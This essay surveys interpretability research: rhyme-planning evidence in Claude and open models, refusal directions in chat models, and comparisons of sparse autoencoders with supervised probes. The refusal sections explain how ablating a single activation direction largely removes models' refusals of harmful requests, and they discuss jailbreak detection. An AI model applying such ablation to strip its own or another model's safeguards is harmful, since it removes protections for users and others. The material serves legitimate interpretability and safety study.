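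Each NLA reads a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, so it can't describe what happens only at other depths. Its builders acknowledge that its early training on Claude's summaries may also bias it, and later training may not remove that bias. Its descriptions may lean towards what a sensible reader of the text would expect the model to be thinking. If so, the tool would be least likely to suggest the hypotheses that researchers most need help finding.

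A poor source of leads also makes a passed test less convincing. Suppose a test passes 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. If 50 out of 100 leads are true, about 40 true and 2.5 false ones will pass, so roughly 6% of the apparent findings are false. If only 10 are true, about 8 true and 4.5 false ones will pass, so 36% of the apparent findings are false. Researchers can lower that share with a better dictionary or a stricter test. If the test passed only 1% of false hypotheses, the poorer source would give about 8 true findings and 0.9 false ones, so about 10% would be false.

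A stricter test doesn't help researchers come up with hypotheses, but using tools with different faults can. For example, the cross-layer transcoder and the ordinary transcoders produced conflicting explanations of how Gemma 2 2B completes the MIT software licence. Someone with only the cross-layer transcoder's graph might never have thought of testing the model on an invented licence. Neither tool was reliable enough to settle the question, but the researchers could tell from the disagreement which experiment to run.

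## Planning in rhyme: a finding made with an imperfect tool

Probably the best example of a sound finding made with a flawed tool concerns a rhyming couplet. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The model could have written that line in two ways. It could have improvised, choosing one word after another and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could have planned, settling on "rabbit" before starting the line and then writing towards it. The couplet is the same either way, so we can't tell from the text alone which happened.

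Anthropic's researchers initially guessed that the model was improvising its rhymes. After studying it with the 30-million-latent CLT, they concluded that it was planning them, even though the tool makes reconstruction errors and often splits one concept into many latents.

### The evidence from Claude

The researchers traced the attribution graph backwards from the word "rabbit". Important parts of the path ran through the line break, the token between the two lines. If the model had improvised, the researchers expected information about rhyme and meaning to come together at the end of the second line instead. Latents on the word "it" activated latents for the rhyming sound, which activated latents for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The latents for these words supported others that promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

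The researchers then changed latents in Claude itself. In one experiment they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" latents and switched on a "green" latent from another poem. They made this change at different tokens, one at a time, and measured how likely the model was to end the line on a different word. Only the change at the line break had an effect. If adding the "green" direction pushed the model towards the word "green" at any token, a change closer to the end of the line should have worked at least as well.

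The candidate word also affected the rest of the line. A graph for the word "like" showed the "rabbit" latents promoting latents for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latents, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison. A model that looked for a rhyme only at the last word would have had no reason to drop "like a starving".

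"Rabbit" and "habit" also rhyme with each other, so if the model had represented only the next line's ending sound at the line break, the researchers would have had nothing specific to "rabbit" to suppress.

Finally, they injected the "rabbit" and "green" latents into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", injecting "green" produced the line "Upon the meadow's verdant green", even though "green" doesn't rhyme with "light".

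Some of the published successes are less impressive. A poem about a bot named Claude continued with "who tried to be helpful and green", where the earlier words do little to prepare for "green". In another poem, the "rabbit" latent produced "a timid hare", so it may represent the animal as much as the word. The 70% figure measures how often the injection determined the ending, whether or not the model built a sensible line around it.

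### Three claims about planning

The statement that Claude plans its rhymes can mean at least three things, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. Before the model writes the line, its activations contain information about the word that will end it.
2. The model uses that information to produce the ending.
3. The model plans in general, in other poems and on other tasks.

Finding information about a model's later output in its earlier internal states is not enough to show that it is planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict the model's output many tokens ahead, but the task requires no plan.

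Hanna and Ameisen require two kinds of causal evidence for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for the later one. For example, in "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may already represent "Austin" when it processes "Texas", and this representation may cause it to write "Austin" later. This would be backward planning only if the representation also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because a model can predict "is" without representing the capital.

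The carrot couplet provides both kinds of evidence, since suppressing "rabbit" changed the ending and the words leading up to it. It is much weaker evidence about how often Claude plans rhymes this way. The 70% figure shows that Claude usually follows a word researchers inject, but it doesn't measure how often Claude chooses one in advance on its own.

Evidence of what Claude normally does has to come from latents that are active without injection. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the CLT may have lacked the right latents or Claude may not have planned the lines, and the researchers could not tell which. They also selected the carrot couplet as a success case.

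The interventions are also limited because, like the California swap, they used the CLT's own directions. But suppressing the "rabbit" latents turned a line about a rabbit into one about a habit, which would be hard to explain if those latents were artifacts with no connection to the model's choice of rhyme. The CLT's boundaries for the concept may still be wrong, as the "timid hare" suggests.

### Replications with sparse dictionaries

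Other researchers have looked for the same mechanism in open models, with mixed results. In a joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations report that the mechanisms found in small models are often less exciting than those in Claude.

To find a rhyme for "bent", for example, models seemed to use latents for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es", alongside latents for "-ent" itself. The models may combine several rough cues, or the transcoder may have split one feature into pieces. The review doesn't settle which explanation is right, and it adds that many graphs had too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

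*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) found no planning when Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, answered the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The researchers used SAEs to look for latents that met two criteria. Each latent had to promote a word that the model would write later, and suppressing it early had to remove that word and change the words leading up to it.

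No group of latents met both criteria. Latents for sounds and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", contributed to "habit", but the latents that promoted the word itself mattered only at the final step. Nainani and colleagues concluded that Gemma was improvising.

This result is weaker evidence against planning than the Claude result is for it. The method looks for latents that promote a specific later word, so it would miss a plan to rhyme with a certain sound. It also searches a set of latents that only has to recover 60% of the model's original prediction, and a plan could lie in what the set leaves out. But the result is evidence against the idea that any model able to complete the couplet must have planned it.

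Hanna and Ameisen tested more couplets on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Ameisen also worked on the Claude study, so this is not a fully independent replication. The models they could explain best wrote most of the second line with little planning. Latents that marked the line's approaching end then made the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound.

Changing the rhyme latents at the end of the first line made the larger models switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming accuracy of about 60% for the largest model. This meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition of forward planning.

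To test for backward planning, the researchers steered the model towards a new rhyme while it wrote a line, then removed the last word and asked the model, still steered, to supply it. If the model had been writing towards the new rhyme, this line should have made the rhyme easier to reach than a line written without steering, but the rhyme was equally easy to reach from both.

The largest model sometimes prepared for a word a short distance ahead. In a small minority of couplets, a latent for a specific word, such as "night", was active before the model wrote a phrase like "in the night".

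### Replications without a sparse dictionary

All these studies could share faults that come from sparse dictionaries. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, avoided them by using difference-in-means directions in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote datasets for ten rhyme families, each a set of words that rhyme with one another, and averaged each model's activations over 85 first lines per family. To steer from "-ick" to "-ain", they added the following direction at a single token:

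**s** = 1.5 × (**m**(-ain) − **m**(-ick))

Here **m** is the average activation for a family. In almost every model, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. The words before the rhyme changed too. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

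Maar and colleagues also checked whether the earlier words in a line set up its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked each model to fill in the missing word. The models no longer had anything to rhyme with, but all of them chose words from the original rhyme family more often than would be expected by chance. When the line had been written under steering, the models similarly favoured the new rhyme.

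This seems to conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's result, since both studies included Qwen-3 models. But the tests differ, and a slight tendency to prepare for the rhyme could beat chance in one and still make no visible difference in the other. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme latents also missed many of them, which may have weakened their steering. Part of what Maar and colleagues saw could instead come from a shared theme. A first line ending in "night" may lead to a second line about darkness, which could end in "light" without any plan to rhyme.

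Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism", but for most of their models, steering worked well only on the last word of the first line. Steering's effect on the ending has a simpler explanation than planning, because the second line has to rhyme with that word. Changing "brick" to "pain" in the prompt would make even a model that improvised end its line differently, and changing the activation on "brick" may have much the same effect.

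Steering at the line break is a better test because that token has no sound of its own, so it can affect the rhyme only if the model has moved information there. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found the same pattern with different methods. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line from earlier activations. Probes at the line break, about eight tokens before the rhyme on average, did much better than probes predicting eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, which did no better than word frequencies. The advantage of probes at the line break over probes at the token after it was clear in the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models.

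On this evidence alone, one might conclude that all three models plan. Ma and Rui then tested whether the models use the information, by means of activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from a different run. For example, they ran a model on a line ending in "fright" but replaced its activations at one token with those from the same line ending in "fear". They then measured how often the second line rhymed with the new word. When they replaced the activations at every layer, the results were:

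| Model | Changed at the last word | Changed at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The Qwen and Llama models therefore had information about the rhyme at the line break but made almost no use of it there. Ma and Rui suggest that a line break may pick up this information simply because it attends to the rhyming word.

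In Gemma-3-27B, the line break replaced the last word as the position that controlled the rhyme at around layer 30 of 62. Changing a single layer there switched the rhyme in up to 63% of cases (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts. Most of the effect came from five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the line break. Changing only what those heads carried switched the rhyme in 57% of cases, while changing randomly chosen heads had no effect.

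Two groups using different data and methods found a mechanism at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, and neither used a sparse dictionary. This makes it much less likely that the mechanism in Claude is an artifact of the CLT. The groups knew where to look because of the Claude study.

The two mechanisms may differ, however. Both groups counted any word in the new rhyme family as a success, so Gemma may represent only the required sound at the line break and choose the word later. The Claude experiments are more specific because they distinguished "rabbit" from "habit".

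### How much of the finding survives

The claim with the widest support is that information about the rhyme is present early, which probes alone can establish. The further claim that this information causes the ending holds for Claude in the couplets where researchers found the information and tested its effect, and a less specific version holds for the two Gemma models. The causal claim fails for the line break in the other models Ma and Rui tested, even where their probes detected the information.

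The CLT's omissions leave a lot of doubt about how often Claude plans, but much less about whether it ever does. The larger weakness is that nobody can independently reproduce the result, which Maar and colleagues attribute to the model being proprietary and the method being complex.

Anthropic could repeat the experiment without the CLT by steering at the line break with a difference-in-means direction. It could compute the direction from two sets of first lines that rhyme with "grab it", one leading Claude to "rabbit" and the other to "habit". Because both words have the same rhyme, switching Claude from one to the other would suggest that the direction represents a chosen word and not just a sound.

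There is good evidence that models plan over very short distances, but no strong version of the claim that they plan in general has held up. When Qwen-3 14B completes "Someone who handles financial records is", it writes "an" because it is about to write "accountant". In Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, suppressing the latents for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had wrongly written "a".

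The researchers found similar planning in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where the model has to work out the number before it can choose between "is" and "are". This counts against the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit. Without using a dictionary, Maar and colleagues found that steering a model towards a different answer also changed its choice between "a" and "an", and this held for all 23 models.

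These abilities seem to be separate, though. In Gemma 2 9B, the attention heads that mattered for rhymes contributed little to answering questions. Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B, which improvised its couplet, sometimes planned when writing short programs. In one case, it wrote a comma because it was going to sort a list by the second item in each entry. When they suppressed the latents for that later step, it closed the bracket instead. It improvised on other programs and at other points in the same program.

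## Refusal directions: a finding made without a sparse dictionary

Chat models usually decline harmful requests, often with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in a model's activations controls this behaviour. They used no sparse dictionary, so the result can't be an artifact of one. Other researchers have since confirmed that such directions affect refusal, but many of them now doubt that there is only one, or that it represents refusal alone.

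### Two tests on thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3). For each model, they computed a direction by subtracting the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean activation on harmful ones, a method called difference in means.

In the first test, they ablated the direction while the models read 100 harmful instructions. The models had refused nearly all of these before, and now refused far fewer. This is evidence that the direction is necessary, in that the models need something that lies along it to refuse. General damage to the models would also have reduced refusals, but their scores on most tests of general ability hardly changed.

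In the second test they added the direction while the models read 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse these too. When asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga "can be dangerous". These refusals are evidence that the direction is sufficient to cause refusal.

The addition and ablation tests compensate for each other's weaknesses. Adding a direction might cause refusal through a mechanism the model never normally uses, but ablation shows that the model's ordinary refusals depend on that direction. Addition also shows that the direction can cause a refusal that wouldn't otherwise occur, which ablation alone can't establish because it might remove only a minor component of refusal.

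"Sufficient" here means sufficient given the rest of the model, because the direction can't trigger a behavior the model never learned. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes Codestral-Mamba, a code model with little safety training. A linear probe could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, but strengthening the refusal direction never made the model refuse, and at high strengths its output broke down.

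### Why researchers consider the effect robust

The method relies on few assumptions, since there is no sparsity penalty or dictionary size to choose and there are no latents to label. The effects were large and appeared in models from several developers. The models are open, unlike the Claude model in the rhyming study, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the experiment.

Later work has added controls. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) examined eight models that refused more often when certain words were inserted into a text. The researchers measured the average shift that these words caused in each model's activations. Subtracting 1.5 times that shift undid 41% to 92% of the increase in refusals. Adding the same amount to the activations on the original text raised refusal by 4 to 39 percentage points, and half that amount always had a smaller effect. Random directions of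 the same length changed refusal by at most two points, so a disturbance of that size doesn't by itself explain the result. *EmoRSS* (2026) also found larger effects from a refusal direction than from random controls.

The effect carries over between some languages but not all. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that, in three models, a direction computed from requests in one language also controlled refusal in others. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found the same for English and Belarusian, but directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik requests had no measurable effect, even on requests in those languages. Safety training had carried over poorly to both. If a model rarely refuses in a language, the averages for harmful and harmless requests may not differ in anything that controls refusal.

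The 2024 finding also concerned models that answer without first writing out a chain of thought. Yang, Meier and colleagues showed in *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) that in a reasoning model, which does write one first, refusal depends on that text as well as on the activations.

### One direction or several

Subtracting one average from another produces one direction, however many mechanisms cause refusal. Suppose a model refuses when either of two numbers in its activation is above zero. If both numbers are 2 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, the difference in means is (2, 2). Ablating that direction turns (2, 2) into (0, 0), so the model stops refusing even though it has two separate triggers.

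Suppose another kind of request raises only the first number, giving (2, 0). Ablating the same direction leaves (1, −1), and the model still refuses. A successful ablation therefore shows that removing one direction is enough to stop refusals of the tested requests, but not that the model has only one mechanism for refusing.

Instead of comparing averages, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to search for directions that pass both tests. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found sets of up to five directions at right angles to one another. Combinations of the form

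**r** = λ₁**b**₁ + λ₂**b**₂ + … + λₙ**b**ₙ

also controlled refusal, provided that no λ was negative. They call such a set of combinations a concept cone. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, though larger Qwen models seemed to support more dimensions than smaller ones. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) saw a similar trend in four models, but left open whether the extra dimensions mean anything.

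A cone doesn't prove that there are several mechanisms, because a single mechanism that added two numbers would respond to an increase in either. Right angles between directions don't prove it either, since Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one direction could weaken a perpendicular one in later layers.

They therefore set a stricter condition, calling two directions "representationally independent" if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several such directions. Each affected refusal much more than a random direction did, and ablating several together affected it more than ablating one.

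This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, but the search might have found ways of controlling the model that the model doesn't normally use. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that specially optimised text could change how strongly one of the directions appeared in the activations, but this doesn't show that the direction plays a part in everyday refusals. They also trained all the directions towards the same target answers, which they acknowledge may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

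### Different reasons to refuse

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared how three models refuse 11 categories of request, including dangerous requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost at right angles. Ablating a safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 30–50% on requests that models decline for other reasons. Those requests resemble the second kind in the two-number example.

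Adding almost any of the 11 directions made a model refuse nearly every request, including harmless ones, and the main difference was in how the refusals were worded. For example, the direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced replies about not being human. Joad and colleagues compare this shared effect to a single control knob. In their results, however, the direction for incomplete requests left Qwen 7B's refusal rate at about 50%, the same as without steering.

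*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Directions for missing knowledge and for safety both generally increased refusal, but the reasons models gave for refusing depended on the direction. Wrongful refusals of harmless requests also seem to have their own structure. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that they are spread over more dimensions than refusals of harmful requests.

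One direction may have worked so well in 2024 partly because the models had learned from their training to refuse in much the same words each time. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on more varied refusal openings can spread refusal over more dimensions, so ablating one direction has less effect.

### Harmfulness and refusal

In the sets that Arditi and colleagues compared, the harmful instructions were also the ones that the models usually refused, so the difference in means could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture. The yoga reply doesn't settle the question, because Gemma may have represented yoga as dangerous and refused for that reason, or it may have begun to refuse and then generated a reason. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the meaning of their directions "remains unclear", and that the directions might represent "harm" or "danger".

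To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. They used versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At the last token of the request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last of the few formatting tokens between the request and the reply, they grouped mainly by whether the model refused.

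Zhao and colleagues then computed a direction at each position. In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone couldn't show how they differed.

To separate harmfulness from refusal, the researchers added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

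The experiment supports the label "harmfulness" better than the label "refusal". A direction that promotes refusals may also promote the word "No", which could hide a change in the model's judgment. But the experiment shows that the two directions have different effects, which a single representation of both properties could not easily explain.

Later studies mostly support a distinction between recognizing harm and refusing, but they differ on how sharp it is. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that harm detection was almost at right angles to the change that produces a refusal at every layer of a multilingual model. But *HARC* (2026) found the two directions closely aligned in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and furthest apart in the late layers. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that even strong recognition of harm did not bring back refusals after the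 researchers switched off the components that normally produce them. This shows that recognition can't cause refusal without those components, but it doesn't rule out an influence when they are working.

Refusal may not depend on harmfulness in every model, either. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared four models and found that refusal seemed to depend on harm in two and on broader moral content in a third, while the fourth was unclear. The "harmfulness" direction could itself mix a judgment of the request with the model's plan for its reply. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that internal readings of harm combine the two and that detection scores can't separate them.

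### A robust effect and a disputed description

The 2024 method left out other refusal directions. Finding a second one refutes the claim that refusal is a single direction, but not the claim that adding the original direction makes the model refuse.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* uses refusal to make a similar distinction. If changing an activation changes refusal, researchers may conclude that the change has this effect under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism.

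Even the direction itself is hard to pin down by adding it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that, to a first approximation, adding a direction **v** changes a model's output by *J***v**. The matrix *J* describes how sensitive the output is to each number in the activation. If another direction **u** has no effect on the output, then *J***u** = 0 and

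*J*(**v** + **u**) = *J***v**

Adding **v** + **u** therefore has the same effect as adding **v**, and we can't tell from the output which of them the model uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested traits such as formality and politeness, not refusal. In one case, two largely opposite directions had similar effects, which might mean that neither had much effect.

Their equation also covers only addition, and ablation can sometimes distinguish directions that have the same effect when added. If a model's output depends only on the first of two numbers, adding (1, 0) or (1, 1) has the same effect. But ablating (1, 0) from the activation (2, 0) leaves (0, 0), while ablating (1, 1) leaves (1, −1), so the output differs. Arditi and colleagues used both tests, so their evidence is stronger than it would be from addition alone, though it still doesn't establish what the direction means.

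### Does the case answer the objection?

The objection mainly concerns sparse dictionaries and replacement models, and the 2024 finding used neither. The finding therefore can't show that a latent is a feature or that an attribution graph is faithful. But it does count against a broader rule that researchers should draw no conclusions about a model's internals until the tools improve, because a researcher who followed that rule in 2024 would have withheld a causal claim that later experiments largely confirmed.

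Others soon had to correct the description that this simple method produced. Someone who favours waiting could argue that descriptions from more complicated tools therefore deserve more suspicion. That is a good reason for caution about descriptions, but many of the corrections came from better experiments with the same basic method. Zhao and colleagues compared different requests at different tokens, and Joad and colleagues looked at more kinds of refusal.

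Sparse dictionaries also contributed to the revisions. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) identified separate sets of latents for harm and refusal shortly before Zhao and colleagues published. The idea was older than either study, since Arditi and colleagues mention earlier papers that claimed harmfulness has its own direction.

Joad and colleagues used SAEs to explain why different refusal directions have such similar effects. They found a core of latents shared across kinds of refusal, and others that were more specialised. A direction rebuilt from the refusal latents typically had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97 with the corresponding difference-in-means direction. Some of this agreement is expected, because they chose latents that were active more often on refused harmful requests than on accepted harmless ones. Steering with randomly chosen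 latents had a much weaker effect, which is better evidence that the refusal latents matter.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that in one small model, an SAE split the refusal direction into several latents, only one of which carried the causal effect. That latent promotes the word "as" in English and Chinese, presumably because the model's refusals often begin with something like "As an AI". If this is correct, the direction largely represented a way of starting a sentence rather than refusal itself.

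The objection does apply to this last claim, which depends on how one dictionary divided up the direction; another might divide it differently. The researchers could test the claim without a dictionary by checking whether the direction still controls refusals that begin with other words.

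## Do the firmest findings come from simple supervised methods?

Researchers found the refusal direction by comparing two labelled sets of requests. The best independent evidence for rhyme planning came from difference-in-means directions, probes and patching. A critic could accept both findings and still reject sparse dictionaries. If the results that have held up came from supervised methods, which learn a concept from labelled examples, defending those results does not defend sparse dictionaries.

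The rhyme case only partly supports this argument, because later researchers knew where to look from a study that used a CLT. A list of successes is also a poor test, since researchers have used different methods on different problems. Comparing methods on the same task is more informative.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task on which they thought SAEs might have an advantage. A classifier had to tell from the activations of Gemma 2 9B whether a user's request was harmful. A harmful request still counted as harmful if the user added a jailbreak, which is text meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse.

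The team trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, because an added instruction asked for something innocent, such as synonyms. One classifier was a dense probe, a linear probe that uses every number in the activation. The others used a single SAE latent or a set of up to 50.

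The dense probe was almost perfect even on unfamiliar prompts, where the researchers had expected the small sets of latents to do better. They expected this because a dense probe has thousands of numbers in which to find accidental patterns, while a few latents that match real concepts should leave less room for them. Classifiers with five or more latents did nearly as well as the dense probe on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations helped, but not enough to match the dense probe.

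However, the SAE helped the dense probe win. One of the latents that best separated the two training sets seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences in format before the final comparison. Otherwise, the dense probe would presumably have learned them too and done worse on new data.

Smith and colleagues called the results disheartening but not enough on their own to change their research direction. But other groups had also reported poor results for SAEs at probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, so the team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, at least in the short term, and study other topics, such as how models differ before and after training. It kept SAEs for exploring mysterious failures. It also warned that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental faults in SAEs from fixable ones, so nobody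 could say whether a better dictionary would have closed the gap.

### Probing on 113 datasets

Because a single task might happen to suit dense probes, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

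They asked whether SAEs would help someone who already had five ordinary methods. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes added to the options. Choosing by validation score prevents a researcher from trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happens to do best on the test data.

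With plenty of data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then made the task harder by using as few as two training examples or making one class rare. On average, SAE probes gave no improvement in either case. When the training data contained wrong labels, they did worse than ordinary logistic regression in a direct comparison. They also generally did worse on eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples.

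Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting misuse of biology. Their method took each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same approach on 60 datasets, SAE probes won on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. But the share fell to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine tokens too, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from a weak baseline.

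SAEs did better in one case where some of the labels were wrong. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a panel of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels. A single SAE latent agreed with the panel on the disputed sentences much more often than ordinary logistic regression did, apparently because it had less freedom to learn the errors. Its overall accuracy against the panel's labels was about the same, so it must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

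### Steering and the dispute over AxBench

A classifier can't show that a direction controls what a model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on both detection and steering in two Gemma 2 models. For each of four layers, it used 500 concepts taken from the automatic labels of SAE latents. The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 synthetic examples. The ordinary SAE method used the latent with the matching label and no examples.

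To score steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept (*c*), followed the instruction (*i*) and was fluent (*f*). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

If any rating is zero, the score is zero. The averages over the four layers were:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
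| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction to detect a concept and steer the model with it at the same time.

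Most of the SAE's deficit in detection disappeared when the researchers used the 144 examples to choose the latent. The dictionary usually had a latent that could detect the concept, but selecting by automatic label led to the wrong one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels were partly to blame. Detection was also an easy test, since counting words scored 0.914 without using the model's activations.

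The steering scores are mixed for supervised methods. Difference in means scored higher than the SAE, but the linear probe scored lower. All three scored far below prompting.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attributed the weak steering results of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to the choice of latents. A latent can respond to a concept without making the model write about it. For example, one latent was active on the word "primary", but at high strength it only made the model repeat "school". Another made the model write naturally about hair, although the words that activated it were not about hair.

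Arad and colleagues tested each latent by amplifying it after the neutral words "In my experience," and checking whether the words it should promote became more likely. The test needs no labelled examples of the concept. After they dropped the latents that did badly, the average steering score at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B rose from 0.293 to 0.546. In AxBench, difference in means scored 0.322 at the same layer and LoRA scored 0.602.

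The comparison favors the SAE, because the higher average appears to leave out concepts whose latents failed the test, while the AxBench scores cover all 500. The set-ups must also have differed in other ways, since the SAE scored 0.293 at that layer before any latents were dropped, but only 0.191 in AxBench. But at layer 31 the SAE scored 0.387 without filtering, against 0.158 for difference in means. That result is at least good evidence that AxBench understated what the dictionary's directions could do.

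Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead used labelled data to choose latents, keeping those that best matched the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". On posts from several of the site's forums, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting was still better, and the method did not work well on Llama 3.1 8B. The concepts also differed from those in AxBench and may have been easier, since prompting did better on them than it had in AxBench.

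In one example, the researchers strengthened an "alcohol" latent and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model correctly answered "Bonsoir", then advised the user to drink responsibly. The answer scored 2 out of 2 for both the concept and the instruction but only 1 for fluency, so its overall score, the harmonic mean of the three, was 1.5. Jørgensen and Hansen call this kind of steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

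Their result shows that a dictionary can contain good steering directions, but they needed labels to find them. Even with labels, the latents with the highest statistical scores are not the best set to steer with, according to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026). The paper also reports that latents pointing in nearly the same direction as a probe tend to work about equally well. The right steering strength also varies from latent to latent. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) could partly predict it from how similar a latent's direction was to its neighbours', though less well in deep layers.

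### Entities that a model does and does not know

SAEs may be more useful when researchers don't already have a concept to look for. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied why a model sometimes refuses to answer a question about an athlete who doesn't exist and sometimes invents an answer. Using SAEs for Gemma 2, they found latents that were active almost only on names the model could recall facts about, and others active almost only on names it couldn't.

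They first asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Each latent then received a score:

*s* = share of unknown entities on which it is active − share of known entities on which it is active

A latent active on 90% of unknown entities and 5% of known ones would score 0.85, the difference between the two rates. The researchers picked the latent whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest. This latent was active on both the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented film "20 Angry Men".

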